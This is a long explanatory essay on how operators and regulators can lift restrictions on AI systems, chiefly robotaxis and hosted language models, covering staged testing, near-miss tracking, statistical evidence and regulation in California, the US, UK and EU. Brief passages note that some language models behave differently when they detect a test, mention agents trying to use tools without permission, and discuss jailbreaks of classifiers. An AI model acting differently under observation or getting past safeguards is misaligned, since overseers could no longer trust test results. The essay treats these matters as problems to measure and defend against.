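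The turn limit suited build-up well because Microsoft could count turns exactly and raise the limit by one at a time. But the company gave little public evidence for each increase, and it was changing the chatbot's behaviour at the same time. When the limit rose without a return of the February headlines, outsiders couldn't tell whether better software had made long conversations safer or whether users and journalists had stopped trying to provoke the chatbot.

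### What an AI system lacks

Flutter testing works as well as it does because engineers have a physical model and a measurable warning sign, and because the approach to the limit is mostly smooth. AI systems usually have weaker versions of these, and some have none.

A flutter model combines the wing's mass and stiffness with the forces of the air, and engineers can use it to predict what should happen at a speed they have never flown. Parts of a self-driving car's behaviour are equally predictable, such as its braking distance on a wet road. But no equation gives the amount of rain at which its neural network will stop recognising a cyclist. A simulator can generate rainy scenes, though it may leave out whatever causes recognition errors in real rain. No comparable calculation exists for predicting which prompt will make a language model fail.

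Without a good model, an operator has to extrapolate from the data, and Lind's results suggest that this is least reliable far from the limit, where a cautious operator starts. An uneventful month at 25 mph may reveal no trend at all, just as the test wing's damping gave no warning below 350 knots. An operator with only good results should therefore be more careful about the size of its next step, and should not treat those results as a reason to skip steps.

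A warning sign is also harder to find for AI systems than for aircraft. Damping can be measured at every speed and falls to zero when flutter begins, so even a single flight without flutter provides useful measurements. Crashes and dangerous answers are rare, and a system that has had none this month may still be close to having one. An operator needs to track something that happens more often and tends to increase before serious failures do.

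An operator also can't always put its operating conditions in order. Speed, rainfall and the number of turns in a conversation run from low to high, but construction sites and chatbot requests have no natural order. The operator can start with simple sites and move to complicated ones, though an unusual sign at a simple site may confuse the car. The operator can still limit how many people have access or what the system may do, but good results with a thousand users don't clear the next thousand in the way that good results at one speed help to clear the next speed, because the new users will ask different questions.

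AI trials differ from flight tests because some users look for weaknesses and some language models behave differently when they detect a test. Results from a visible trial may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

### Shadow running, supervision and near misses

In shadow running, the AI system receives real inputs and the operator records what it would have done, while a person or an older system stays in control. A robotaxi company could have human drivers take its cars through heavy rain and compare the drivers' steering and braking with the software's. The provider of a hosted model can run a new version on stored requests, if its privacy terms allow, without showing anyone the answers. Shadow running is the safest way to collect data from excluded conditions, and an operator can begin it on the first day of a restriction.

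Shadow running becomes less informative once the new system's choice differs from what was actually done. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver did not, the rest of the recording shows traffic reacting to a car that stayed in its lane. If a new model gives a different answer at the second turn of an eight-turn conversation, the user's later messages respond to something the new model never wrote. Shadow running is therefore better at revealing bad individual decisions than failures that build up over time, such as Bing Chat's behaviour in long conversations.

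Supervised operation fills part of that gap, because the AI system acts and has to deal with the consequences while a person stands by to intervene. The supervisor needs to be attentive and have enough time to react. In the two seconds a person might take to react, a car travels about 22 metres at 25 mph and 58 metres at 65 mph. Supervision therefore protects less as the speed range widens. It is also tedious when the system works well. Each point on NASA's test wing took about 90 seconds to measure, with engineers concentrating on a specific question, whereas a safety driver may watch an uneventful road for hours, as the one in Tempe was supposed to do. A second person, shorter shifts, and cameras that check whether the driver is watching all help.

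For an AI agent, the equivalent is a period in which it proposes changes and a person carries them out. The operator can then see how often and why the person rejects proposals before letting the agent make changes itself.

Near misses are the closest substitute for damping. For a self-driving car, they might include late braking, narrow gaps and takeovers by a safety driver. A model's provider could count harmful answers that a second filter caught, or an agent's attempts to use a tool without permission. These events are frequent enough to show a trend, but their link to serious failures is statistical and can change when the software does.

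Suppose a robotaxi company counts emergency stops as near misses, then adjusts its software to reduce false alarms, and emergency stops fall by half. The near-miss rate has improved, but the cars are no safer, and they are more dangerous if some of the cancelled stops were for real pedestrians. Uber's one-second delay and Gulfstream's higher warning threshold each reduced unwanted alarms before a fatal crash. An operator should have people review a sample of the events that no longer trigger the alarm. It also needs another source of near-miss data, such as video or reports from other road users, because a car that never detected a pedestrian won't record that it nearly hit one.

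### A build-up for a robotaxi in the rain

These substitutes work better together. In an invented example, a company has restricted its cars to rain of up to 5 mm an hour, repaired the software and wants to return to 15 mm. It writes down a prediction before each step. During shadow running, it counts the software's dangerous disagreements with the human driver, and later how often a safety driver has to take over.

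| Step | Maximum rain, mm an hour | Who controls the car | Predicted events per 1,000 miles | Observed events per 1,000 miles | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Human driver, software in shadow | 3 | 3.2 | Continue |
| 2 | 8 | Software with a safety driver | 2 | 2.1 | Continue |
| 3 | 11 | Software with a safety driver | 2.5 | 6 | Stop and return to 8 |

The company should stop at step 3 if it has driven enough miles to rule out chance, because its prediction was wrong by more than a factor of two and it doesn't know why. It should do so even though nobody has crashed and it may consider six interventions in 1,000 miles tolerable. A result far below the prediction would also need explaining, since the safety drivers may have missed events or the rainy days may have had unusually light traffic.

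Suppose the company reviews the recordings and finds that most of the interventions happened behind lorries, whose spray blinded the sensors. The relevant condition was then rain combined with traffic, which the first step missed because the human drivers had kept well back from lorries. The company can restrict the cars to roads with few lorries, or make them leave a larger gap, and then write a new prediction for 11 mm an hour. Going on to 15 mm an hour because nobody had been hurt would have repeated the G650 team's mistake.

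An operator should change one condition at a time where it can. If it raised the rain limit, added night driving and removed the safety driver in the same week, it could not tell which change had caused a rise in near misses. It should also leave enough time between steps for slow problems to appear. An F-35's engine, for example, failed weeks after the manoeuvres that had damaged it.

The company will probably update its software before it reaches the last step. Stoliker's handbook warns that even a minor change to an aircraft's structure can have major effects on flutter, so engineers have to establish the aircraft's stability again. The company has good reason to be as careful with a retrained neural network and repeat earlier steps, but if it repeated all of them after every weekly update, it would never finish. It could instead run each update in shadow on the recordings from every completed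 step, return to supervised driving wherever the results differ, and otherwise leave the software unchanged until the cars have cleared the next limit.

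## How much evidence a wider domain needs

A company that brings a system back in steps has to decide at each step how many miles without an incident are enough. For a system that never changes and always runs in the same conditions, a short calculation gives the number, which is usually higher than people expect. But real systems change often, and an operator collects almost no miles in the conditions it has excluded.

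### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − λ, and its chance of driving *n* miles is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. For small λ, this is almost exactly:

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ miles}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run is the λ that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so λ is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* miles without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, because at a higher rate a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance.

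In an invented example, a fault caused one failure per 100,000 miles before engineers repaired it.

| Clean miles since the repair | Chance of such a run if the repair did nothing | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 per 33,000 miles |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 | Under 0.01% | 1 per 333,000 miles |
| 3,000,000 | Practically zero | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |

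A clean run as long as the old average gap between failures is therefore weak evidence. After 300,000 clean miles, the company can be fairly sure that the repair reduced failures. To show that the repair cut them tenfold, it needs 3 million clean miles. If one failure occurs along the way, it needs about 4.7 million miles in total, and if two occur, about 6.3 million. The company should decide in advance how far it will drive and how many failures it will accept, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it can stop whenever the figures look good.

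Even a successful repair may fail this test. If the repair cut failures exactly tenfold, the car would have only a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without a failure. If it cut them a hundredfold, the chance would be 74%.

The miles also have to be driven in the conditions where the fault appears. If it appears only in freeway work zones and the fleet drives 10,000 miles a month there, 300,000 miles would take two and a half years and 3 million would take 25 years.

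### From 1.3 million miles to 270 million

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The paper concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances required, and that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety. Paddock said at the time that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target and a safety factor of two, which raises the distance to 844 million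 miles.

Fleets have grown much faster than RAND expected. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. That is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but Waymo used successive versions of its software over those miles, and RAND's calculation applies only if nobody died. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died over that distance with human drivers, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough.

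The mileage is much more informative about common events. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026, a difference far too large to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

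### Starting from what engineers already know

The rule of three leaves out everything that engineers learned before the test. If they have reproduced a failure, found its cause and seen the repaired software handle it in a thousand simulations, they have good reason to expect fewer failures on the road. Bayesian statistics can combine this expectation with the road results, but the usual method requires a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when the test produces few failures or none, the estimate depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

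Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe it, the assessor supplies only three inputs:

- an engineering goal, which is a failure rate well below the required limit;
- the probability, before the road test, that the developers reached that goal;
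- the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since a tyre can burst on a car with perfect software.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these inputs. The researchers proved which one leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test. For a test with no failures, this prior puts all the probability on two failure rates. If the developers reached their goal, the car fails at exactly the goal rate. If they missed it, the car fails at a rate just above the limit. An unsafe car of this kind is the hardest to detect, because a much worse one would soon have failed.

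The researchers set the limit at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence, the odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1. Since 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, the clean run has to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the run has to multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

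The same calculation works for the invented repair. If the limit is one failure per million miles and the goal is one per 10 million, the company needs the following distances for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the repair reached its goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

A company that wants its cars back on the road has a reason to choose 90%. A regulator could ask how many of the company's earlier repairs of similar faults had worked. If one in five had failed, the company would struggle to defend a figure above 80%.

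In the researchers' first example, a single death would raise the distance the method requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the worst case that fits the inputs, a car that met its engineering goal would be almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. The method can never support a claim that the car is safer than that goal, however far it drives without a failure.

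### Extending confidence a little at a time

An operator may only need to know whether the fleet is likely to get through the next few months without an accident, rather than the failure rate for all time. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far ahead a clean record justifies confidence, and call this the confidence horizon.

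The assessor supplies the probability that the system had no dangerous faults, as judged before operation began. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. A system that failed constantly would have failed already, and one that almost never failed would be unlikely to fail soon. The worst case is a failure rate in between, at which the system could have survived so far by luck but has a fair chance of failing in the next period. The table gives the results for 95% confidence.

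| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Horizon in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |

At 92%, two clean months justify confidence in the next ten if the fleet stays the same size. If the company adds cars at a steady rate from the start, one clean year covers only about another year and a half, because the fleet drives more in each later month. An operator can use the horizon to decide how fast to expand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar argument for airliners. A regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months of a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports the next six months with a larger fleet.

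Few engineers would give a complex self-driving system much chance of having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues recommend the method mainly for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines, and for the early operation of more complex ones. The method may also suit a restriction, because an operator can reasonably believe that one particular fault is completely gone. But a single accident destroys all the confidence, and the calculation holds only while the system and its operating conditions stay the same. The researchers also warn that repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

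### Old miles in new conditions

An operator can't apply one failure rate to a whole domain when the rate differs between conditions. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a failure, 10,000 of them in freeway work zones. Its overall failure rate is probably below one per 333,000 miles, but for work zones the data show only that the rate is probably below one per 3,300 miles. Another million failure-free miles on city streets would lower only the overall figure.

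Waymo's record has this weakness. The safety hub on Waymo's website compares the company's cars with human drivers on surface streets, which exclude freeways. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Despite a good record on those roads, Waymo had repeated incidents in construction zones that led to California's freeway ban (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

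Miles driven in the old conditions count for more when the assessor is surer that the new conditions are no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this effect for a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles there. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city because the assessor had 90% confidence in the engineering goal for the first city but has no separate confidence for the second.

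After a restriction, the operator is in a worse position than any of these, because it excluded the conditions believing they were more dangerous. In the researchers' example, if the assessor has 10% confidence or less that the new conditions are at least as safe, the method gives no assurance about them. The operator then has to build a separate case for the excluded conditions.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The example is a favourable case because the car moves to easier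 conditions, whereas an operator that lifts a restriction usually moves to harder ones.

A software update raises the same problem even if the car stays on its old streets. Zhao and colleagues' figures for the second city apply equally to a second version of the software, so 99% confidence that an update did no harm requires 19 million miles of driving. If each of ten updates has an independent 1% chance of making the car worse, there is about a 10% chance that at least one did. The 2026 paper leaves software changes to future work, so it does not help an operator that retrains its model and widens the domain at the same time.

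### How a restriction cuts off its own evidence

A restriction stops the operator from collecting the data it needs to lift the restriction. In the opening example, a robotaxi company barred from freeway work zones went from driving 10,000 miles a month in them to 200. Better enforcement of the ban would leave the company with even less data. The remaining 200 miles are also a poor sample, because they come mostly from work zones that were missing from the map.

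Restricting deployment makes some kinds of safety argument impossible at first. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global criteria, such as the overall crash rate, from criteria for particular scenarios. To assess global criteria, a company has to gather statistics while the vehicle operates in its intended environment. It can't do that under a restriction, so it has to start with the scenario criteria and add the statistics later.

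A broad restriction reduces the evidence available for lifting it. If a company bars its self-driving cars from all freeways because they can't reliably detect work zones, it also stops collecting data on open freeways, where their performance wasn't in doubt. After a year and a dozen software updates, the old freeway record will be much less relevant to the current software.

The company or regulator can write the restriction so that less evidence about the excluded conditions is lost. It can ban driverless trips but allow supervised ones, set aside a number of test miles each month, and require shadow running in the excluded conditions. A minimum test mileage, like the one California sets for permits, helps only if enough of the miles are driven in the conditions that caused the trouble.

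### Filling the gap

According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. By then its cars had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 20 million on public roads, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

An assessor can't simply add simulated miles to real ones, because the simulator may leave out whatever causes the failure. Slides from a workshop talk by Strigini (2025) illustrate how much a small doubt like this matters. If 90% of new airliner models have an accident once in 10 million flights, but 10% have one in every hundred flights, the risk on a new model is about one in a thousand per flight, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 10%.

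For the invented repair, suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator misses the real cause and the repair did nothing. The expected failure rate on the road is then at least one per million miles, however many simulated miles the company adds. To reduce that rate, the company has to check the simulator itself, for example by recreating the original incidents in it and seeing whether the old software fails as it did on the road.

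On a closed course, the company can test the car's real sensors on real cones and barriers, fit hundreds of encounters into a week, and count encounters instead of miles. If the car drives through 300 staged work zones without a failure, it probably fails in fewer than 1% of work zones like those. But engineers choose which ones to stage and may miss a layout that the car can't handle. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a 2025 paper, calls for firmer rules on when such testing can stop and how much risk remains.

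Supervised driving covers layouts that nobody thought to stage, but the supervisor's interventions hide some of the results. If a safety driver brakes and no collision follows, the car might have stopped without the driver's help or might have hit someone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for automatic safety monitors. Engineers have to use the data recorded before the intervention to estimate what would have happened without it, and the estimate depends on how they model the car and other road users.

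The log also has to record the kind of each failure. In an example from the same paper, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. The researchers found that assessors using such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

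### A safety case for the wider domain

None of this evidence is enough alone, so companies combine it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to build one. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, found that their most fundamental problem was judging whether they had enough evidence. None of the companies reported a generally effective solution.

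Waymo has published the twelve criteria it uses to approve a software release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes each one, and the table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Criteria | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Find and manage hazards | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards, met the requirements and dealt with known bugs |
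| Drive well | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, rules of the road | Results against human benchmarks, and against target rates for improper stops and traffic violations |
| Avoid the worst outcomes | Vulnerable road users, high severity | Behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often engineers still discover new dangerous scenarios |
| Respond after release | Field safety | Whether staff can detect new risks and suspend all or part of the service |

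Reviewers use data from earlier releases only where those releases remain "behaviorally relevant". Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a release with conditions. It chooses which new conditions to include, how quickly the release reaches the fleet, and how many miles the cars may drive in each city.

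The paper gives no numerical targets, and the board weighs the twelve results by judgement instead of adding them up. An outsider therefore can't tell how close a release came to failing. Waymo published the criteria about a year before its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, so the releases involved had presumably met those criteria.

For an extension after a restriction, a company could organise its case around these claims:

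1. The new boundary is exact. A letter from Waymo to the California Public Utilities Commission, for instance, attached a statement and map of the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on November 21, 2025.
2. Engineers can reproduce the original failures with the old software, and the new software handles all of them.
3. The new software also handles recorded and staged cases that engineers did not use in designing the repair.
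4. In supervised driving, interventions were about as frequent as predicted, and staff reviewed each one.
5. If the argument is wrong, a limit on mileage keeps the likely harm small.
6. A named event will bring the restriction back, and somebody outside the project can order it.

The fifth claim can make up for thin evidence elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the repair did nothing and the car still fails once per 100,000 miles. If the company limits the first month to 10,000 miles in the restored conditions, the chance of a failure from this fault is about 1%. With 300,000 miles, it would be about 9.5%.

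### Language models and deliberate attackers

A language model's provider can use the rule of three to estimate the rate of accidental errors. If staff review 3,000 randomly chosen answers to newly permitted medical questions and find no dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous answers to similar questions is probably below one in 1,000.

The rule doesn't work for attacks, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in 10 million gets past a classifier. A random test of 3 million prompts would include no such prompt 74% of the time. An attacker who finds one can use it in every request and post it online, and anyone who copies it will succeed almost every time.

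Waymo's cybersecurity criterion would suit a language model better. Reviewers estimate an attacker's chance of success from "the difficulty of developing and executing such an attack", and weigh it against the harm the attack could do. A provider could measure how much skilled effort it takes to get past its safeguards. The hours and days that the UK's AI Security Institute spent jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 are a rough measure of that effort.

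Even a long test without a successful attack leaves considerable uncertainty about whether one is possible. If ten teams each spend 100 hours attacking a new classifier and none gets through, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three successes per 1,000 hours. If the public spends 10,000 hours attacking it in the first week, up to 30 successes would be consistent with the test. The true limit could be higher, since outside attackers may be more skilled than the testers and can build on each other's partial successes.

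The provider therefore can't count on keeping every attacker out, so its case for lifting a restriction also has to show what a successful attacker would gain beyond what existing tools offer, how quickly staff would notice, and how soon they could block the method or withdraw the feature. The provider could give verified users access first, as a robotaxi company might begin with a few thousand miles.

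Providers of hosted models lose less data under a restriction than robotaxi companies do. A car kept away from flooded roads records nothing about them, but people continue to send a model forbidden requests, which the provider can store and run a new classifier on. The attacks among them were aimed at the old classifier, and attackers will adapt to the new one, so the provider still needs skilled testers to attack the new version before lifting the restriction.

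## Who may impose a restriction and who may lift it

A company that has assembled a safety case for lifting a restriction still needs someone to accept it. The company can usually accept its own case if it imposed the restriction itself, but if a regulator ordered it, the law determines what the company has to show and to whom. Legal systems differ in what allows a regulator to intervene, how narrowly it can draw the restriction, what ends the restriction, and who checks the company's account.

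### California before and after April 2026

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a self-driving company's permit, and it seldom did either. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, names two companies the DMV had acted against, Pony.ai and Cruise.

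In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car wrongly treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The department took away the company's permit, although Pony.ai corrected the code at once and the later recall covered only three vehicles. When the department returned the permit in late 2022, it required a safety driver.

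In August 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles wanted to limit Cruise's robotaxis while leaving the company's permit in force. It had no power to order this, so it negotiated a 50% cut to the fleet. After a crash that October, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part in which the car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

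The rules adopted on April 28, 2026 let the California DMV itself order limits on autonomous vehicle operations. Under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted text for commercial services, the department may reduce the number of vehicles in an area, exclude certain places, road types or weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the car. The last option lets the company keep collecting supervised data.

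The department may restrict a permit when it decides the circumstances don't require full suspension or revocation. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, and its grounds include an unreasonable risk of injury, misleading information, and a failure to answer its questions. It can act immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an imminent hazard for its freeway order of November 11.

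The threshold for emergency action may have risen. The earlier rules let the California DMV order an immediate suspension if it found the vehicles "not safe for the public's operation". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the new wording is clearer and matches thresholds used by the US Department of Transportation. In federal trucking law, an imminent hazard is a condition that substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death unless it is stopped immediately. A lawyer for a robotaxi company could argue that cars that only block traffic don't meet that test. The slower route gives the DMV more freedom because the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington points out.

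A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the department must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. Under the slower procedure, a company that requests a hearing within ten days can have it before the order takes effect, and the department must postpone the order if it hasn't decided by then. In both procedures, the department's director or one of its employees judges the case.

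To end a restriction, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. Once the department is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction. The department added this duty to the rules on suspensions and restrictions after manufacturers complained that they had no clear way to get them lifted. But the rules set no deadline for its decision, no minimum test mileage and no role for an outside reviewer. The department says it may consult technical experts when it reviews safety cases, and nothing prevents it from also consulting them when it decides whether to lift a restriction.

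### Test miles for a first permit and for a wider one

California is more specific about new permits. A company has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and heavy vehicles can drive up to 400,000 of those miles outside California.

These minimums are too low to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Waymo's comparison implied that human drivers would have about one injury crash per 263,000 miles. A car with five times that rate would have about a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Driving those miles can reveal a serious fault and gives the department records of hard braking and stranded cars, but most of the argument that the car is safe enough has to come from the safety case.

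A company with an existing permit needs approval to add a road type or an area, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, change its operating hours, or operate in conditions the permit excludes. To get approval, it must file an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. The test miles must cover the "intended operational design domain", but the rules don't specify how many must be in the new conditions, so a company adding freeways could presumably drive most of the miles on city streets.

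A company that has lost freeway access through a restriction faces no such minimum, so it has fewer fixed requirements to meet than a company that has never driven on freeways, even though its cars have already failed there. The department can make up for this by demanding more data before it declares itself satisfied. Publishing those demands when it imposes the restriction would be fairer to everyone.

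### A restriction that ends by itself

Local emergency officials in California can now impose a much smaller restriction. They send a company an electronic boundary around, say, a fire, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The officials set the duration and can extend it.

A restriction on robotaxis can end without proof that the cars are safe only if it responds to a temporary hazard, such as a fire, and not to a fault in the cars. If a company's robotaxis repeatedly drove into fire scenes, the fire department could keep them away from each fire, but the DMV would have to deal with the fault.

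### Recalls and interim remedies

Congress wrote federal recall law mainly for cars that customers own. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and then repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the owner. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but a contested order takes much longer.

A manufacturer that still runs its vehicles can file a narrower scope of operation as an interim remedy, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into a San Antonio creek. The company chooses the boundary, which can be as fine as its maps and software allow, and decides when to move from the interim remedy to a final one. NHTSA doesn't approve remedies in advance, though it can question one that looks inadequate, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot recall.

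Rental car law offers a precedent for keeping a vehicle in service under a temporary measure. Since 2016, US law has barred large rental companies from renting out cars with open recalls. If no repair is available yet, a company may still rent out a car after taking steps the manufacturer has specified to remove the danger. Once a repair becomes available, the company must make it before renting the car out again. A robotaxi restriction filed with NHTSA has no comparable end point unless the company sets one.

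Waymo's flood recall still had no final remedy in May, and an open recall of this kind allows the California DMV to suspend the affected vehicles immediately. The DMV doesn't have to do so, and suspending a whole fleet because its owner promptly reported a fault would discourage other companies from reporting faults. The DMV could avoid this by announcing that it will normally accept an interim restriction if the company supplies weekly evidence that the restriction works.

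### Proposals in Congress

NHTSA has no general power to hold a driving system to the conditions its manufacturer designed it for. Senator Edward Markey's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give it that power. The bill covers any system that steers and controls speed continuously, including those a driver must supervise. The manufacturer would have to define the system's operational design domain (ODD), send the definition to NHTSA, publish it, and ensure that the system never operated outside it.

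Hawkins reports in *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill* that Markey's office says NHTSA could also fine companies that define their domains "too broadly". The bill's text is less clear on this, because it sets fines for operating outside the domain, and the manufacturer writes the definition. NHTSA would probably have to argue that conditions in which a system is unsafe can't be part of its domain, since the bill defines a domain as the conditions in which the system is designed to work safely. "Safely" means with "no more than an inconsequential risk", and few systems on ordinary roads would clearly meet that standard.

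The bill has no provisions for restrictions after an incident. A manufacturer could widen its domain by filing a new declaration, and any objection from NHTSA would have to come afterwards. The bill would therefore enforce a boundary without specifying who should approve removing it.

The bill was introduced in December 2025 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Stay in Your Lane Act*. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Hawkins expected the bill to have an easier path if Democrats won the midterm elections, which they did, so Markey may well introduce it again.

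Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that a competing House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would write the ODD into federal law and require a safety case. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill, which a House panel advanced that February, would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles. If Congress overrode California's rules without giving NHTSA similar powers, regulators would have to rely mainly on recalls.

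### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances, and only if it can do so safely and legally there. The government can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, for example if the vehicle no longer passes that test. It could therefore withdraw permission for motorways but keep it for city streets. Before restoring motorways, it would presumably have to be satisfied that the vehicle passed the test there again. The Act's safety target is a level at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a clearer standard than "deficiencies addressed". The full system is untested in practice because the government plans to bring it into force in the second half of 2027.

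The EU's AI Act leaves most vehicle rules to other legislation, but it applies similar ideas to high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and medicine. The provider states the system's "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use, and organisations that use the system must follow the provider's instructions. A provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't, a national authority can restrict the system or ban it from the market.

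Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation into the cause.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU institutions moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

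### Agreeing the terms of a change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for deciding in advance what evidence a later change will need. It clears a medical device for particular "indications for use", meaning the condition the device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. These limits restrict the manufacturer's marketing much more than they do doctors, who may lawfully use a cleared device for other purposes. If a device is likely to cause death or serious harm, the FDA can order its manufacturer to stop distributing it.

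Since December 2022, American law has also allowed predetermined change control plans. When a company applies for clearance, it can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without a new application, as long as the results meet the agreed criteria and the device keeps its intended use. A company whose software reads X-rays from two brands of scanner might agree with the FDA on the accuracy the software must reach before the company adds a third. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider documented at the original assessment.

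Regulators could write restrictions the same way. An order barring a robotaxi from freeway work zones might specify how many staged work zones the vehicle must pass, how many supervised miles it must drive and the highest acceptable intervention rate. The company would know what to aim for, and the regulator would find it harder to give in to pressure or keep adding demands.

Agreeing on the tests for lifting a restriction would be risky straight after an incident, when nobody may understand the cause. Gulfstream's engineers would have agreed to a test of the yaw damper, and the G650 would have passed it. A company could also tune its software to the agreed tests. The regulator could decide at once how much evidence it requires, choose the test scenarios after investigators have reported, and keep some of them secret.

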